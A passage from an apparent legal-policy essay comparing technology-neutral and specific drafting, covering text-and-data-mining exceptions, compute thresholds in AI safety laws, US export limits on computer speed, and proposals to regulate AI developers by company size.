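The EU's and Singapore's definitions of mining are technology-neutral, meaning that they do not depend on a particular technique. Legislators usually write this way so that a law will not go out of date. *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), by the copyright scholar Brad Greenberg, criticises this practice because a neutral text commits the legislature to treating later inventions like earlier ones before anyone knows how the later ones will affect the interests at stake. The policy judgment behind a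 law may therefore go out of date even if its wording does not. Singapore's ministry relies on neutrality to answer people who say that Parliament never considered generative AI. This answers an objection about the law's wording, but it does not answer Greenberg's objection to neutral drafting itself.

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 took the opposite approach. It required makers of digital audio recorders to build in a limit on making copies of copies and to pay a royalty, but it defined the recorders narrowly, by the kind of recording they copied from. In 1999 an appeal court held that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, fell outside the definition because it copied music files from a computer's hard disk. The duties therefore did not apply to the devices that by then mattered most.

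Paul Ohm, a law professor, nevertheless favored specific wording in a 2010 article on surveillance law. He argued that a specific law that goes out of date forces the legislature to think again, while a neutral one expands without debate. The Rio did not prompt Congress to think again, and the definition was never extended to MP3 players, although the record companies had good reason to ask for it. Specific wording does more good when those who would benefit from a new law can get parliamentary time for it, as British developers nearly did for a wider mining exception.

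### Whether permissions grow and duties shrink

The copyright exception seems to cover too much and the safety law too little. When models became much more capable, Europe's permission to mine came to cover them, at least on Szpunar's reading. California's duties missed most of this year's Claude models, including some at the frontier. If permissions generally grew with technology while duties stopped covering the models they were meant for, that would be an important result, because developers would gain each time.

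The Rio and the four mining laws show that it does not hold in general. How open a text's wording is matters more than what it permits or requires.

| | Open wording | Closed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The EU's mining exceptions came to cover chatbot training on Szpunar's reading | Britain's section 29A still covers only non-commercial research |
| Duty or prohibition | The reproduction right came to cover a file held in memory for a second | The Audio Home Recording Act missed MP3 players |

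Numerical thresholds need separate treatment because the quantities they measure change over time. The American alternative minimum tax began in 1969 in response to 155 rich households that had paid no federal income tax. Congress did not link its thresholds to inflation, so incomes rose past them, and by 2012 about four million households owed the tax. For the same reason, a fixed FLOP threshold covers more companies as computation gets cheaper.

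A compute threshold that triggers a duty also stops covering models of a given ability as engineers need fewer operations to reach it. Caputo (2025) described this weakness early on, noting that officials could follow the few companies that were scaling up pretraining, the main training run, but that the rules would lose their basis if the gains started to come from elsewhere. The same drift would widen a permission capped by computation. In the quantity draft above, the general model needed 63 times the permitted computation. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 2.3 years.

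The remaining asymmetry is political, because whoever benefits from the drift can wait while the other side has to persuade a legislature to act. This favours developers in the EU and California, but not in Britain.

### Forty years of counting operations

Governments have some experience of keeping such a number up to date. In the 1990s American exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed, which officials measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit depended on the buyer's country. For civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, successive presidents announced these limits:

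| Announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit did not change for almost four years, then rose five times in two and a half. Ordinary computers had become fast enough to reach it, and manufacturers complained that they needed licences for machines that foreign rivals sold freely. In 1997 Congress slowed the increases by making the president wait 180 days after reporting certain ones. In August 1999, during one of these waits, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough that selling it to some buyers required a licence. Apple boasted in a television advertisement that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

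Officials were also measuring the wrong thing, which was a more serious problem. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that limits on the performance of single machines were ineffective because a buyer could link many smaller ones together. The Commerce Department replaced the MTOPS measure in 2006 and has since raised the limit under the new measure too.

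The government raised the limit on computer speed because it could no longer keep the older machines from anyone. A computer that was fast enough for weapons research in 1995 was still just as useful for it in 2002. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart had explained the reasoning in *Building on the Basics* (1995). A limit is worth having only if it is above the speed of machines that buyers can get anyway and below the speed that some important military task requires. No limit works once the first speed exceeds the second. The same test applies to an AI threshold aimed at a particular danger. Once anyone can train a model with the dangerous ability on chips that nobody monitors, lowering the threshold further will cover more companies but will not contain the ability.

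Export officials have also tightened a limit quickly. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded both a set processing speed and a data-transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers chips with a transfer rate of 400. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the transfer rate from its test and added a measure of performance for a given chip area. Its measure of processing speed multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers involved, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, an adjustment that California's FLOP count doesn't make. The two episodes suggest that officials who have the power to change a number use it, but act fastest when pressed by a company with a product to sell or a government with a rival in mind.

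### Ways of keeping a law up to date

A law with an expiry date lapses unless it is renewed, whereas the 2019 directive, which the EU Commission only has a duty to review, stays in force if nothing happens. The US has used expiry dates for mining since October 2021, when the Librarian of Congress let university researchers break the digital locks on films and e-books for text and data mining. The permission lasts three years at a time, and the Librarian renewed and slightly widened it in October 2024, after researchers had explained how they used it. If the EU's general mining exception had worked this way, developers would have had to ask for renewal when chatbots were already on the market, and copyright owners could have objected. But a company would hesitate to build a business on a permission that might lapse in three years, so expiry dates suit research better than investment.

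The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold, but no Californian official can change the state's. An American agency that used such a power would have to expect lawsuits. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses two relevant court doctrines. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they require clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of major importance. A legislature that lets an agency change a threshold therefore has to say so plainly, and preferably also say which way the threshold should move and why. The AI Act does not give a direction or a reason.

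American drug law shows how officials can add individual cases to a list. In the early 1980s chemists slightly altered banned drugs to make new ones that weren't on the federal list. In 1984 Congress let the government ban a substance temporarily without the usual long procedure, and in 1986 it added a standard that covers drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones. Most cases still rely on the list, because dealers and police can read it, and the other powers cover what it misses. The Commission's power to designate models serves the same purpose in the AI Act, but police find new drugs by seizing them, and there is no equivalent way to find small AI models.

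**Capability tests.** A test of whether a model can break into a company's network measures the danger directly, so better algorithms do not make the threshold obsolete. Its borderline cases are also more relevant than those of a FLOP count, because they are at least models that might be dangerous. But a developer can test only a model that already exists, and the score depends on how hard the testers try, so a company can stay below the threshold by putting less effort into testing. Regulators would have to run the tests themselves or pay independent testers. They could still use a FLOP count to choose which models to test, as Heim and Koessler propose.

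The Munich court's approach to memorised lyrics is something like a capability test for copyright, and it shares the drawback that the result comes only after training.

### Duties on companies instead of models

The AI safety laws mostly identify a model first and then its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Coverage could depend on a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that frontier AI frameworks diverge on what to govern, though they have converged on similar duties, such as assessing risks and protecting model weights.

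Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for tying duties to the company. If they were, it would not matter how many operations each Claude model took to train, or whether a small model was distilled from a large one in the same laboratory. A company also takes risks that are not tied to any single release, such as poor security or the use of an unreleased model in its own research. Officials could check spending against audited accounts more easily than they could reconstruct a training run.

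California's revenue test does part of this, but it applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model, so coverage still depends on the FLOP count. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would remove the FLOP count.

Banking shows how a size threshold can fail. After the 2008 crisis, Congress applied stricter supervision to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, leaving the Federal Reserve some discretion over banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that looser rules for banks of its size had contributed to the failure. Size was a reasonable guide to which banks mattered, but Congress misjudged the threshold. A small laboratory that trains a highly capable model cheaply, perhaps by distilling someone else's, would escape a spending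 test in the same way, and falling costs make such laboratories more likely. A regulator would therefore also need the power to designate companies that fall below the threshold.

Tying the definition to company size would also do little for copyright owners. A start-up that already has a model to build on can adapt it to imitate one novelist in about an hour on a single rented chip, which costs roughly two dollars. A duty that applied only to large developers would help the novelist against the company that trained the general model, which took almost nothing from her in particular, but not against the start-up selling novels in her style.
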